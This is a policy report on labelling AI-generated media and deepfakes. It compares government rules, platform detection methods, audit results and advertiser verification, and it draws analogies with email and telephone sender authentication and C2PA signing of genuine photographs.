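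Cutting C off from card payments would remove no income, though a web host or platform could still refuse to serve it.

### Private companies as judges

Critics object that this method lets companies punish people without a hearing. A bank can close an account without proving anything to a judge, and the customer may not learn what the evidence was or who complained. Companies also tend to refuse lawful customers along with unlawful ones, because they lose little by refusing a lawful customer but risk a fine by keeping an unlawful one. In July 2025 the game shop itch.io hid all its adult games from search, including lawful ones, because payment companies had raised concerns after a pressure group's campaign.

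The danger is greater when officials apply the pressure, because they can get a company to do what a court would not let them order. In 2015 a sheriff in Illinois pressed Visa and Mastercard to stop serving Backpage, a classified advertising site that carried adverts for sex, and both did. A federal appeals court ruled that his threats violated the First Amendment. The 47 attorneys general who wrote to payment companies in 2025 asked for voluntary action, but a request from so many prosecutors is hard to ignore.

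Supporters can reply that companies have always chosen their customers, and that a test purchase is good evidence of what a site sells. Waiting for a court can also mean waiting indefinitely when the operator hides behind a company in Belize. But courts can sometimes reach operators. Mantzarlis (2026), in *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*, describes a campaign of lawsuits that began with 16 websites in August 2024.

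Requiring companies to give notice and reasons and to hear appeals, with exceptions for urgent cases, can meet much of the objection. On the grounds for refusal, Gibson and colleagues want action limited to abusive services, to protect lawful sexual expression, and suggest looking at how a site advertises itself. A service that invites customers to undress "your girlfriend" is easy to classify, and the EU's ban now gives companies a rule made by legislators.

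A missing label is a much worse reason to close an account. A bank would have to decide whether a video was satire, whether an editor had reviewed a text and whether the person who posted it was acting in a professional capacity. It lacks the evidence and expertise to do that, and the easiest way to avoid the risk would be to refuse anyone who publishes AI-generated content.

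## Can platforms label what producers abroad leave unlabelled?

When someone complains about a deepfake, a social network has the video, the account that posted it and, if it is an advert, the buyer's payment details, whereas a bank has only the payment. The largest platforms also have offices and revenue in many of the countries where people watch, so a government can make them label what B or C posts without first finding either of them. But platforms recognise AI content mainly by the marks that generators put on it, and B and C can choose a generator that adds none.

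### What governments expect of platforms

China has the most detailed rules. Under Article 6 of its labelling measures, in AGORA's translation, a platform must check the metadata of uploaded files and add a visible label in one of three grades. If the metadata records that AI made the file, the platform labels it as AI-generated. If there is no such record but the uploader declares the use of AI, the platform labels it as possibly AI-generated. If there is neither but the platform finds a visible label or other traces of AI, it labels the file as suspected AI-generated. The platform must also add its own name or code and a reference number to the metadata. According to Inside Privacy, the metadata also records the grade, so another platform can read it later.

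Only the third grade can catch a producer who omits the marks and lies about it, and that grade depends on the platform looking for traces of AI generation. Yu Yonghe, a senior official at the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, explained in a February 2026 article that the rules do not require platforms to detect AI content, in view of their technical abilities. Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China’s AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules* translates the article.

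India's rules go further by requiring the largest social media companies to use technical means to check what uploaders declare. A company that knowingly lets unlabelled synthetic content through can lose its legal protection against liability for what its users post. This gives companies a reason not to rely on uploaders' declarations alone, but the rule can work only as well as the checking software does.

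The EU leaves more to the platforms. The Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as harm to elections or public health. Article 35 lists prominent labels on deepfakes as one possible measure. According to *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026), platforms are not directly obliged to use these labels, but the Commission clearly expects them to in its guidance. According to *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (2026), the Commission's election guidelines also recommend easy tools for users to label their own posts, and labels that stay on when others share the content on the same platform.

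Article 50 of the AI Act does not bind platforms that merely carry content, and some legal scholars doubt that a platform would have to remove a post because it lacks a label that Article 50 requires.

From 1 January 2027, California will require platforms with more than two million monthly users to read provenance metadata that follows an established standard, and will forbid them from knowingly removing it. They must also make the information "conspicuously available" (law quoted in The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps*, 2025). If B's video has no provenance metadata, the platform will have no such information to show.

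Taiwan's 2024 anti-fraud law requires advertising platforms to disclose who placed and paid for an advert, and whether it uses AI or deepfake technology to show a person. Taiwan can therefore penalise a platform company such as Meta when the advertiser is out of reach.

### What each check catches

Suppose B uploads a deepfake of a television presenter recommending an investment. A typical platform can check it in four ways before deciding whether to label it.

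A platform can first read the metadata, which takes little computing and gives a reliable answer if the record is intact. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) found that nine platforms, including Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, mention looking for such records. This check finds nothing in B's case because B's own model adds no record, but it would help if B had carelessly used a service like A's.

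The platform can then test for known watermarks. Each company's watermark needs its own detector, and in August 2026 Indicator found detectors for only six of thirteen AI companies. The missing detectors matter less for B, whose model adds no watermark. Marks of either kind can also be lost or removed before a file reaches the platform.

The third check is a *classifier*, software trained to recognise AI content from the picture or sound itself. It is the only one of the four that needs no cooperation from the generator or the uploader. Pinterest uses classifiers alongside metadata, and YouTube introduced an internal detection system in May 2026. X does not disclose its methods.

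Even a good classifier makes many mistakes when most uploads are genuine. Suppose a platform checks a million uploads, of which 50,000 are AI-generated. If the classifier catches 80 per cent of those and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest, it labels 40,000 AI posts and 9,500 genuine ones, so almost one label in five is wrong. If only 10,000 of the uploads are AI-generated, it labels 8,000 of them and 9,900 genuine posts, so most of the labels are wrong. The platform can adjust the classifier to flag fewer genuine posts, but then it misses more AI posts.

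These error rates are invented, because platforms publish little about how well their systems work. Tests of general-purpose chatbots, which are not built for the task, give some idea of the difficulty. The Decoder reported that ChatGPT missed 92 per cent of fake videos made with OpenAI's own Sora generator. Even when the visible watermark was intact, Grok missed 30 per cent and ChatGPT 7.5 per cent, while Google's Gemini missed none.

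Finally, the platform can ask uploaders whether their content is AI-generated. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that creators had added 42 per cent of the AI labels the researchers saw on Instagram and 37 per cent of those on TikTok, so asking does produce labels from people willing to answer honestly, but B will answer no.

### How many generators mark their output

The first two checks depend on generators adding marks. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, generated images with 50 widely used systems and looked for marks in the files and the documentation. Nineteen of the 50 added a machine-readable mark to at least some images.

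Companies that ran their own models added marks most often, in eight of ten cases. Only three of the 15 apps and websites that offered other developers' models under their own brand added them. Several systems used models from Stability AI or Black Forest Labs, which supply a watermarking tool, but produced images with no detectable watermark. Only 3 of 40 systems had a provider listed in an EU country.

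The researchers published this in 2025, more than a year before the EU's duty began, so the share is probably higher now. But the apps that most often left out the marks were the kind whose providers a European regulator would have the most trouble finding.

### Do platforms label content that carries a mark?

Several tests since 2025 have shown that platforms often miss files from well-known generators, even though these files usually contain a mark.

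| Test | What the testers uploaded | What platforms labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 posts with AI images or video, on five platforms | 169 posts (33%) |
| The Washington Post, October 2025 | One marked Sora video, on eight platforms | One platform, in a description that viewers had to open |
| Indicator, March 2026 | More than 200 images and videos, on five platforms | From 14% on Instagram to 67% on LinkedIn and Pinterest |
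| Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 | 17 files from ten generators, 59 uploads to four platforms | 36 uploads (61%) |

In the first test, Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own AI tools, and TikTok labelled only videos made with its in-app tool. In March 2026, LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube recognised everything made with OpenAI's models, according to IPTC, a standards body for news media. But some images from Meta's generator got no label on LinkedIn, TikTok or YouTube, although Instagram recognised them.

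Instagram seems to have improved most. It labelled 15 of 105 test images in March and 14 of 17 files in September, but the files differed, so the results are not directly comparable. The September researchers also used one new account on a single day. X labelled only 7 of the 17 files. Free tools could detect a mark in 15 of the 17, so the platforms could have recognised most of the files they missed.

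All of these tests used files straight from the generator, so they show how platforms treat producers who make no effort to hide. Rijsbosch and colleagues also examined what people actually post, collecting 10,722 posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube at the end of August 2026. They used search words such as "flood", "war" and "trump", along with some AI terms. Three of the researchers then checked a random sample of 500 posts against the Commission's definition of a deepfake.

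The researchers found 43 deepfakes among the posts returned by the non-AI search words. Fourteen of these, or 33 per cent, had an AI label on the platform. With so few posts, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from a fifth to nearly half. Only one of the 43 mentioned AI in its caption. Deepfakes in the whole sample had a median of 160,000 views. When the researchers checked again two to four weeks later, platforms or posters had deleted only four of them.

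The real labelling rate may be lower still, because the researchers counted a post as AI-generated only if they saw clear signs of it. Five posts that they could not identify as AI-generated had a platform label, which suggests software can sometimes detect what experts miss. The study did not compare local and foreign producers, so it cannot show whether posts from abroad are less likely to be labelled.

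By its own count, TikTok had labelled more than 3 billion videos by July 2026 (Gupta, 2026, *AI content is about to get labelled, watermarked and scrutinised on TikTok*). But nobody outside the company knows how many AI videos it carried without a label, so the total doesn't show what share of its AI videos were labelled.

### Enforcement in China

Judging by published totals, China has enforced its labelling rules more actively than any other country. Yu wrote that within about four months of the rules taking effect, the main generators had labelled more than 150 billion items and platforms had added notices to more than 220 million posts. People never publish most of what they generate, so these figures do not show that platforms missed the remaining items.

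TechNode (2026) reported that in February 2026 Chinese authorities penalised 13,421 accounts and removed more than 543,000 items in a campaign against unlabelled AI content. In April China's cyberspace regulator ordered three ByteDance services, the video editor Jianying, the app Maoxiang and the generator Jimeng AI, to comply with the labelling rules, and penalised those responsible (Reuters, *China's cyberspace regulator warns ByteDance apps, website over AI-content labelling*, 2026). According to MLex, the regulator has also had apps removed from app stores for failing to label AI content.

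A wider campaign against the misuse of AI began that same month. According to *中國網信辦整治AI應用亂象 已查處賬號4.9萬餘個* (2026), a report by the Hong Kong news agency 香港中通社, the authorities acted against more than 14,000 AI products and 26,000 accounts in the first phase, and against 2,400 websites and apps and 49,000 accounts in the second. They removed more than 11 million items altogether. The campaign also covered impersonation, violent or vulgar content and harm to children, so the totals do not show how many cases involved a missing label.

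None of these reports names a foreign producer. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026), from the state news agency, lists the platforms, AI services and app stores that tightened their checks, all of them Chinese. Some of the penalised accounts may have belonged to people abroad. But China blocks Facebook, YouTube and X, and requires people to register their real identity before posting on Chinese platforms, so foreign producers have far fewer ways to reach people there than in Europe. Much of the protection against foreign content comes from these older controls, which a democracy would be unlikely to copy just to enforce AI labels.

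### Penalties that a platform can impose

Platforms can also punish a missing label themselves, wherever the producer lives. On 2 December 2026 Instagram announced that it would stop recommending users who fail to label realistic AI images and videos, according to *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling* (Hutchinson, 2026). Instagram already required these labels, but many creators ignored the rule.

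This could hurt C, because new accounts under false identities have few followers and depend on recommendations to find an audience. C can avoid the penalty by labelling its videos, as the rule intends, or by making videos that Instagram fails to recognise as AI-generated. It is too early to know which will happen more often.

B pays for its audience, so losing recommendations would matter less to it. Since 1 June 2026 Meta has scanned every advert on Facebook and Instagram and labelled images and video made with generative AI, including those made with other companies' tools. Advertisers cannot opt out. Compare the Cloud's *Seven platforms, one rule* reports that undisclosed AI content has become one of the leading reasons for rejecting adverts. Those rejections show that the scans have an effect, but they don't show how many of B's adverts still get through.

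### Checking who pays for an advert

Checking advertisers' identity is the measure aimed most directly at B. Before accepting an advert, the platform asks for an identity document or company registration and checks that it is genuine. The platform doesn't have to decide whether AI made the video, so the check avoids the classifier's errors and works equally well on adverts made with open-weight models. It also gives the police a name to start from when a victim complains.

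B can still use stolen documents, pay someone else to register, or take over a verified business's account. But replacing a verified account costs more than replacing an email address, so the checks can make each takedown more expensive for B.

For most adverts, EU law does not require platforms to check the advertiser's documents. The Digital Services Act requires them to show on whose behalf an advert appears and who paid for it. In November 2025 EU negotiators agreed on payment rules that would require advertisers of financial services to show the largest platforms that they are authorised to offer those services. The rules would cover B's investment advert if the platform recognised it as an advert for financial services.

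Taiwan has gone further by fining a platform. In May 2025 its digital ministry fined Meta 1 million Taiwan dollars (about 33,000 US dollars) because some Facebook adverts did not disclose who had placed or paid for them. This fine did not concern missing AI notices. It was tiny for a company of Meta's size, but Taiwanese law allows much larger ones, and the ministry has since fined Meta again.

The best evidence of an effect also comes from Taiwan. Reuters reported in December 2025, citing internal Meta documents, that scam adverts there fell sharply after Meta began verifying advertisers. However, the adverts that Meta blocked in Taiwan became more likely to reach people in other countries. Researchers found the same kind of displacement with the Budapest Convention. A country that does not require checks may therefore receive more of B's adverts because other countries do.

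Verification costs platforms money, for the checks and in lost advertising, which helps explain why they have not introduced it everywhere. It can also burden small businesses that lack the right documents. These costs seem modest compared with what victims lose, and they fall on people who are buying access to an audience.

C is harder to stop this way, because it relies mostly on ordinary posts. Governments could extend identity checks to everyone who posts, as China has. But dissidents and whistleblowers would lose their anonymity, and a state agency could still give its staff convincing documents.

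### Wrong labels and uneven detection

A mistaken AI label can harm an honest creator, as some studies find that people engage less with posts labelled as AI. Instagram has acknowledged that its systems "may not always get this right" and lets creators ask for a review. YouTube lets creators remove a label that its internal detection system added, but not one based on more reliable evidence such as metadata. However, B could presumably remove a correct label just as easily as an honest creator could remove a mistaken one.

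China's graded labels instead show viewers how strong the evidence is that content is AI-generated. A photographer whose real picture is labelled "suspected" may still lose readers, but the platform has not stated something false as fact.

People also disagree about what needs a label. In the 2026 audit, pairs of researchers using the same written rules reached only moderate to substantial agreement on the main questions before they discussed their differences. A platform's moderators, working faster and in many more languages, are unlikely to agree more.

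Even a correct mark can mislead. Anthropic acknowledges that its watermark shows only that a model was involved. Nemecek and colleagues note that text a person wrote and Claude edited can therefore carry it too. No company has published how often its detector wrongly flags text.

The errors may affect some groups more than others. *Who Gets Flagged?* (Nemecek, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which native and non-native English speakers used AI only for permitted editing of their essays. The software changed more of the non-native speakers' words, so their essays carried stronger watermarks and a detector was more likely to treat them as AI-written.

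A review of seven sets of tests that researchers use to compare watermarking methods found that only one, for audio, reported results by language or population group. That set covered 25 languages, and error rates were unusual for some, including Georgian. Under some conditions, detectors also wrongly found a watermark in women's speech more often than in men's.

Neither the EU's AI Act nor China's labelling measures require anyone to test deepfake detection separately in each language. A platform could therefore meet an overall accuracy target while missing many more deepfakes in Georgian than in English, and C could target Georgian speakers as a result.

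## What does a missing label tell a viewer?

People will keep seeing AI-made videos without a label, because platforms will go on missing some and B and C don't want to label theirs. A missing label is fair evidence that a video is not AI-made, but it is not evidence that the video is honest. As law-abiding producers comply, it even becomes a very weak sign that the video is dishonest. Experiments suggest that some viewers wrongly take a missing label as a sign of honesty, though the effect is small and one study found almost none overall. Email and telephone companies have tried the reverse approach, in which honest senders prove who they are and everyone else is treated with more suspicion.

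### A thousand videos

Suppose that of 1,000 realistic videos, 800 are genuine, 150 are AI-made by law-abiding producers and 50 are AI-made to deceive. If nobody labels anything, a video picked at random has a 20 per cent chance of being AI-made and a 5 per cent chance of being deceptive.

Now suppose a law leads producers to label 90 per cent of the law-abiding AI videos. That takes 135 videos out of the unlabelled group and leaves 865, of which 800 are genuine, 15 are law-abiding AI videos and the same 50 are deceptive. The chance that an unlabelled video is AI-made falls to 65 in 865, or 7.5 per cent, but the chance that it is deceptive rises to 50 in 865, or 5.8 per cent.

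| Law-abiding AI videos with a label | Videos without a label | Chance that an unlabelled video is AI-made | Chance that it is deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 20% | 5.0% |
| Half | 925 | 13.5% | 5.4% |
| Two-thirds | 900 | 11.1% | 5.6% |
| 90% | 865 | 7.5% | 5.8% |
| All | 850 | 5.9% | 5.9% |

Two-thirds is about the best that any platform managed in Indicator's test of March 2026.

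Better compliance makes a missing label a better guide to whether AI was involved, but not to whether a video is deceptive. The 50 deceptive videos stay unlabelled whatever the law-abiding producers do, so their share of the unlabelled videos grows as compliance improves. In this example, compliance can remove at most 150 videos from the unlabelled group, so that share never passes 5.9 per cent. It would rise further if law-abiding AI videos were more common. With 400 genuine videos, 550 law-abiding AI videos and 50 deceptive ones, 90 per cent compliance would leave 505 videos unlabelled, about one in ten of them deceptive.

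The example also assumes that no deceptive video ever gets a label. Some might, if B carelessly used a service that marks its output or a platform's software detected them. At 90 per cent compliance, labels on eight of the 50 deceptive videos would bring the risk back below 5 per cent. For someone worried about deception, those eight labels would be more useful than perfect compliance by everyone else.

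Viewers cannot make up for a missing label by looking more closely. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025), people distinguished real portraits from AI-made ones only slightly better than chance. They needed more than ten seconds on average to do meaningfully better than guessing, which is longer than most people give a post while scrolling. The participants were probably more familiar with AI than the general public.

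### What people infer from a missing label

A rise from 5 to 5.8 per cent would hardly matter if viewers stayed as careful as before, but the larger worry is that they may become less careful. The FTC warned in 2005 that a missing email label could confuse consumers. Psychologists later measured a similar effect with fact-checks on news headlines, where warnings on some headlines made those without warnings seem more accurate. They called this the *implied truth effect*.

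Pennycook and colleagues, who named the effect in 2020, found that warnings lowered belief in marked headlines by about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1 and raised belief in unmarked headlines by about 0.01. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, cite these figures and test whether AI labels have the same effect on images.

Researchers showed 877 German Instagram users twelve posts each, half with AI-made images and half with genuine news photographs. One group saw no labels. In the other two, three of the six AI images carried a label, either "AI-generated" or "Misleading". The researchers then asked whether the event in each picture had really happened.

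Both labels lowered belief in the images that carried them by about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.27 standard deviations, and the wording made no detectable difference. Belief in unlabelled images rose by 0.019, about a fifth as much. The rise was clear for genuine photographs, where more trust does no harm. For unlabelled AI images it was about half as large and not statistically significant, but the study was too small to establish whether the two rises differ. Its participants were also young, averaging 31 years old, and skilled with the internet.

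If these effects carried over to the thousand videos, the 135 labels would remove roughly 12 times as much belief as the 50 deceptive videos would gain. But this ratio overstates the labels' benefit, because most of the lost belief would be in videos whose makers were not trying to fool anyone.

*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports a similar result from two much larger experiments, in which 11,044 people judged political news posts. Labelling only some of the AI images made the unlabelled content seem more authentic. The labels also made people less willing to believe and share posts whose claims were true.

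People may be reading "AI-generated" as "false". *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) tested this with 1,354 people in the United States and the EU. Each judged 24 posts that paired a true or false claim with an AI image or an ordinary photograph. Labels helped people reject false claims that came with AI images. But they also made people doubt true claims that came with AI images, and believe more false claims that came with ordinary photographs. Overall, people who saw labels were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. C could exploit the labels without using AI, by putting a false caption on an old photograph. Even so, about three-quarters of the participants who had seen the labels wanted them on real platforms.

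Some studies find little or no spillover from labelled to unlabelled content. In *It Works When It Works* (2025), Sanderson, Tucker and Zhong found that seeing labelled AI images had almost no total effect on how people judged later AI images without a label. According to them, the labels implied that unlabelled images were authentic but also made people more sceptical of images in general, and these two influences cancelled out. An earlier study of AI labels on headlines also found no spillover.

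These are all surveys in which people judge a few posts and know they are being surveyed. They suggest a small effect that may vary with the kind of content and how suspicious people already are. They cannot show how months of seeing partly labelled feeds would affect people.

Explaining the labelling system to people may not be enough to prevent the mistake. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) notes that the implied truth effect persisted in earlier research even after people were told how the labelling worked. Pennycook and colleagues found that putting a "verified" label on true headlines as well removed the effect.

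### How email came to check its senders

Email had a similar problem. Its original design did not check the sender's address, so a fraudster could put a bank's address in the "From" line. Three standards now let the receiving server check that address.

SPF (Sender Policy Framework) lets the owner of a domain such as example.com publish a list of the servers that may send its mail. Under DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), the sending server adds a cryptographic signature, and the receiver checks it against a public key that the domain's owner has published. DMARC requires the domain that passed SPF or DKIM to match the one in the "From" address that the reader sees, and it lets the owner ask receivers to deliver, quarantine or reject mail that fails.

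The standards were optional until the companies that receive the mail began to insist on them. In 2022 Google began requiring some form of authentication for mail to Gmail, and the number of unauthenticated messages reaching its users fell by 75 per cent, according to *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* (Kumaran, 2023). Since February 2024 Google and Yahoo have required bulk senders to authenticate their mail, offer an easy way to unsubscribe and keep the share of their mail that users report as spam to no more than 0.3 per cent. Gmail defines a bulk sender as anyone who sends 5,000 or more messages a day to its accounts.

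Google's rules for email senders depend on where the mailbox is, not where the sender lives. HKCERT, Hong Kong's computer emergency team, published them for local readers in *Google now blocks spoofed emails for better phishing protection*, and the City of Montreal's *Changes at Gmail and Yahoo starting from February 1st, 2024* told senders that the guidelines applied "without exception". Google did not need a court or a foreign regulator to enforce them. It began rejecting some non-compliant mail in April 2024, and its *Email sender guidelines FAQ* says it stepped up enforcement in November 2025, with permanent rejections.

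Google reported 65 per cent fewer unauthenticated messages to Gmail users, 265 billion fewer in 2024, and 50 per cent more bulk senders following the best security practices. Valimail, which sells authentication services, cites these figures, which are Google's own, in *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*. They measure the use of authentication, so they do not show how much fraud stopped.

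Much of it could continue, because authentication proves which domain sent a message, not whether the sender is honest. B can register a domain that looks like a bank's, publish the right records and send perfectly authenticated mail. The limit on spam reports matters because, once a domain is hard to forge, complaints about its mail count against it and B has to keep buying new domains. An honest company can also meet Gmail's rules without asking receivers to act against mail that forges its name, because Google accepts a DMARC policy of "none".

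### Signed telephone calls

American telephone companies use a similar system called STIR/SHAKEN, a set of standards for signing the caller's number. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a proposal for stricter rules, explains how it works. The carrier where a call starts attaches a digital signature and a grade of A, B or C. An A means that the carrier vouches for both the customer and the customer's right to use the number. A B or C means that the carrier knows less, and a carrier that only passes on somebody else's call can give no more than a C. The carrier at the other end checks the signature and can use the result to decide whether to block the call or warn its own customer.

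Calls from abroad enter through *gateway providers*, American carriers that receive them directly from foreign ones. If such a call shows an American number and arrives unsigned, the gateway must sign it. The gateway must also take reasonable steps to ensure that the foreign carrier is not sending large numbers of illegal calls, and it may accept calls only from carriers listed in an FCC database. The FCC can therefore act against the gateway even when the foreign carrier may be beyond its reach. In April 2026 it proposed a $4.5 million fine against the gateway provider Voxbeam. Roth Jackson's *FCC Proposes $4.5 Million Fine Against Gateway Provider* (2026) reports that Voxbeam had allegedly taken calls from an unlisted foreign carrier, including suspected robocalls that impersonated American banks.

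The results are modest. Among hundreds of carriers that use software from TransNexus, 38 per cent of calls arrived signed in September 2025 (TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from September 2025*, 2025). By August 2026 the share was 54.8 per cent, the highest the company had seen (TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026*, 2026). Small carriers with old equipment account for many of the unsigned calls. TNS (2026), another telecoms company, found that the largest carriers signed 85 per cent of the calls they exchanged with each other in 2025, while smaller carriers signed 17.5 per cent.

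A call's signature gives some information about whether it is a robocall. In August 2026, robocalls made up 1.6 per cent of calls graded A, 7.8 per cent of calls graded C and 3.2 per cent of all calls. But the ten carriers with the highest share of robocalls among their signed calls gave 71 per cent of those calls an A. These carriers either did not know their customers or did not care, so a grade is only as reliable as the carrier that gives it.

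Americans still received 18.9 billion robocalls in the first four months of 2025, nearly 12 per cent more than a year earlier, according to TMCnet's *Robocalls Aren't Going Away* (2025), though some robocalls are lawful. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Weighs Efforts to Address Robocalls as Industry Pushes Back* (2026) reported that the measures had reduced some forms of number falsification but had not fully stopped scam calls, particularly from overseas.

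Scam callers abroad also make their calls look domestic. Bankers' associations told the FCC that most illegal calls now start inside the United States, because the callers set up American telephone companies. Once the victim answers, a second call over the internet connects them to a scammer overseas. In October 2025 the FCC asked for comments on requiring gateways to mark foreign calls and phones to display the mark, according to Mondaq. A call that starts inside the United States might never carry that mark, even if the scammer is overseas.

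The people who run the system can at least withdraw a carrier's right to sign. Many carriers left the authorised list and others joined it in 2025, after FCC enforcement and other orders, according to the *2025 STIGA Public Report* (2026) from STI-GA, the industry body that governs the system.

### Signing genuine photographs and video

The C2PA record that AI generators use to disclose their output can also authenticate a genuine picture, if a camera or a publisher signs it. In October 2023, Leica's M11-P became the first consumer camera to do this, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Adobe has since built the record into its editing programs, and browsers and platforms are adding ways to check it. YouTube shows a "captured with a camera" notice when the record supports it, and Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone signs its photographs.

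Most genuine pictures probably still reach viewers without a record of their origin, because few cameras add one, and screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads remove it. So for now, viewers can learn almost nothing from a missing record.

The record can also be wrong when it is present. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) describes how someone used a Nikon camera to sign an AI-made image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, one of Adobe's checking tools still reported the signature as valid, another company's tool reported it as invalid, and neither mentioned the revocation. C2PA makes checking for revoked certificates optional because of concerns about users' privacy. Conversely, an image from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed in January 2025 and failed a year later, although nobody had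 changed the file. The paper advises against relying on C2PA for journalism or legal evidence yet.

Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, written for Microsoft, which helped to found C2PA. But they too conclude that an ordinary offline camera cannot give high-confidence proof, and that cameras need a protected area in their hardware. They also warn of "reversal" attacks, which make real pictures look fake. For example, someone could use an AI tool to make a trivial change to a genuine photograph. The file would then carry a truthful record of AI editing, and platforms would label it accordingly. Showing viewers which part of the picture changed would help.

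A valid signature does not prove that a picture is true, so C could set up a sham news outlet and, if it obtained a certificate, sign every video in that outlet's name. As with B's look-alike domain, viewers would need some way to learn which signers have a good record.

### Who would be left without proof

The thousand videos also show how many people must sign before it makes sense to be cautious about the rest. Suppose again that 90 per cent of the law-abiding AI videos have labels, and that some of the genuine videos now carry a valid signature. Assume too, in the method's favour, that deceivers never obtain one.

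| Genuine videos with a signature | Videos with neither signature nor label | Genuine videos among them | Chance that one of them is deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 865 | 800 | 5.8% |
| 10% | 785 | 720 | 6.4% |
| Half | 465 | 400 | 10.8% |
| 95% | 105 | 40 | 47.6% |

If 10 per cent of genuine videos were signed, a viewer who distrusted everything unmarked would reject 720 genuine videos to avoid 50 deceptive ones. At 95 per cent the suspicion is reasonable, but it still falls on the 40 honest people who could not or would not sign. Email providers could introduce their rules with less harm because the strictest ones applied only to senders of thousands of messages a day, who could be expected to change their settings. Someone filming a flood on an old phone cannot be expected to do the same.

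News outlets already suffer when readers mistake real photographs for AI images. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults the same news article with either a news agency's photograph or a similar AI image. Many thought the real photograph was AI-generated. People who believed they had seen an AI image were about 10 percentage points less likely to want the outlet's newsletter or to rate the outlet highly, even when the photograph was real. Some of them may have already distrusted the outlet, which would explain part of the difference.

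Other people have labelling tools but good reason not to use them. A C2PA record can state who made a picture, when and where, which is dangerous for someone filming police violence under an authoritarian government. To allow for this, the standard lets some data, such as location, stay outside the protected part of the file so that it can be removed later. But Golaszewski and colleagues changed the location in a Pixel photograph, and a checking tool displayed the false location without a warning. They propose extra signatures to cover such removals.

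A publisher can sometimes vouch for a witness instead. C2PA lets a signer add a record to an existing file, so an editor who has checked a video could sign it for the newspaper and leave out the witness's name. This works only where an outlet is free to publish the video and has the staff to check it.
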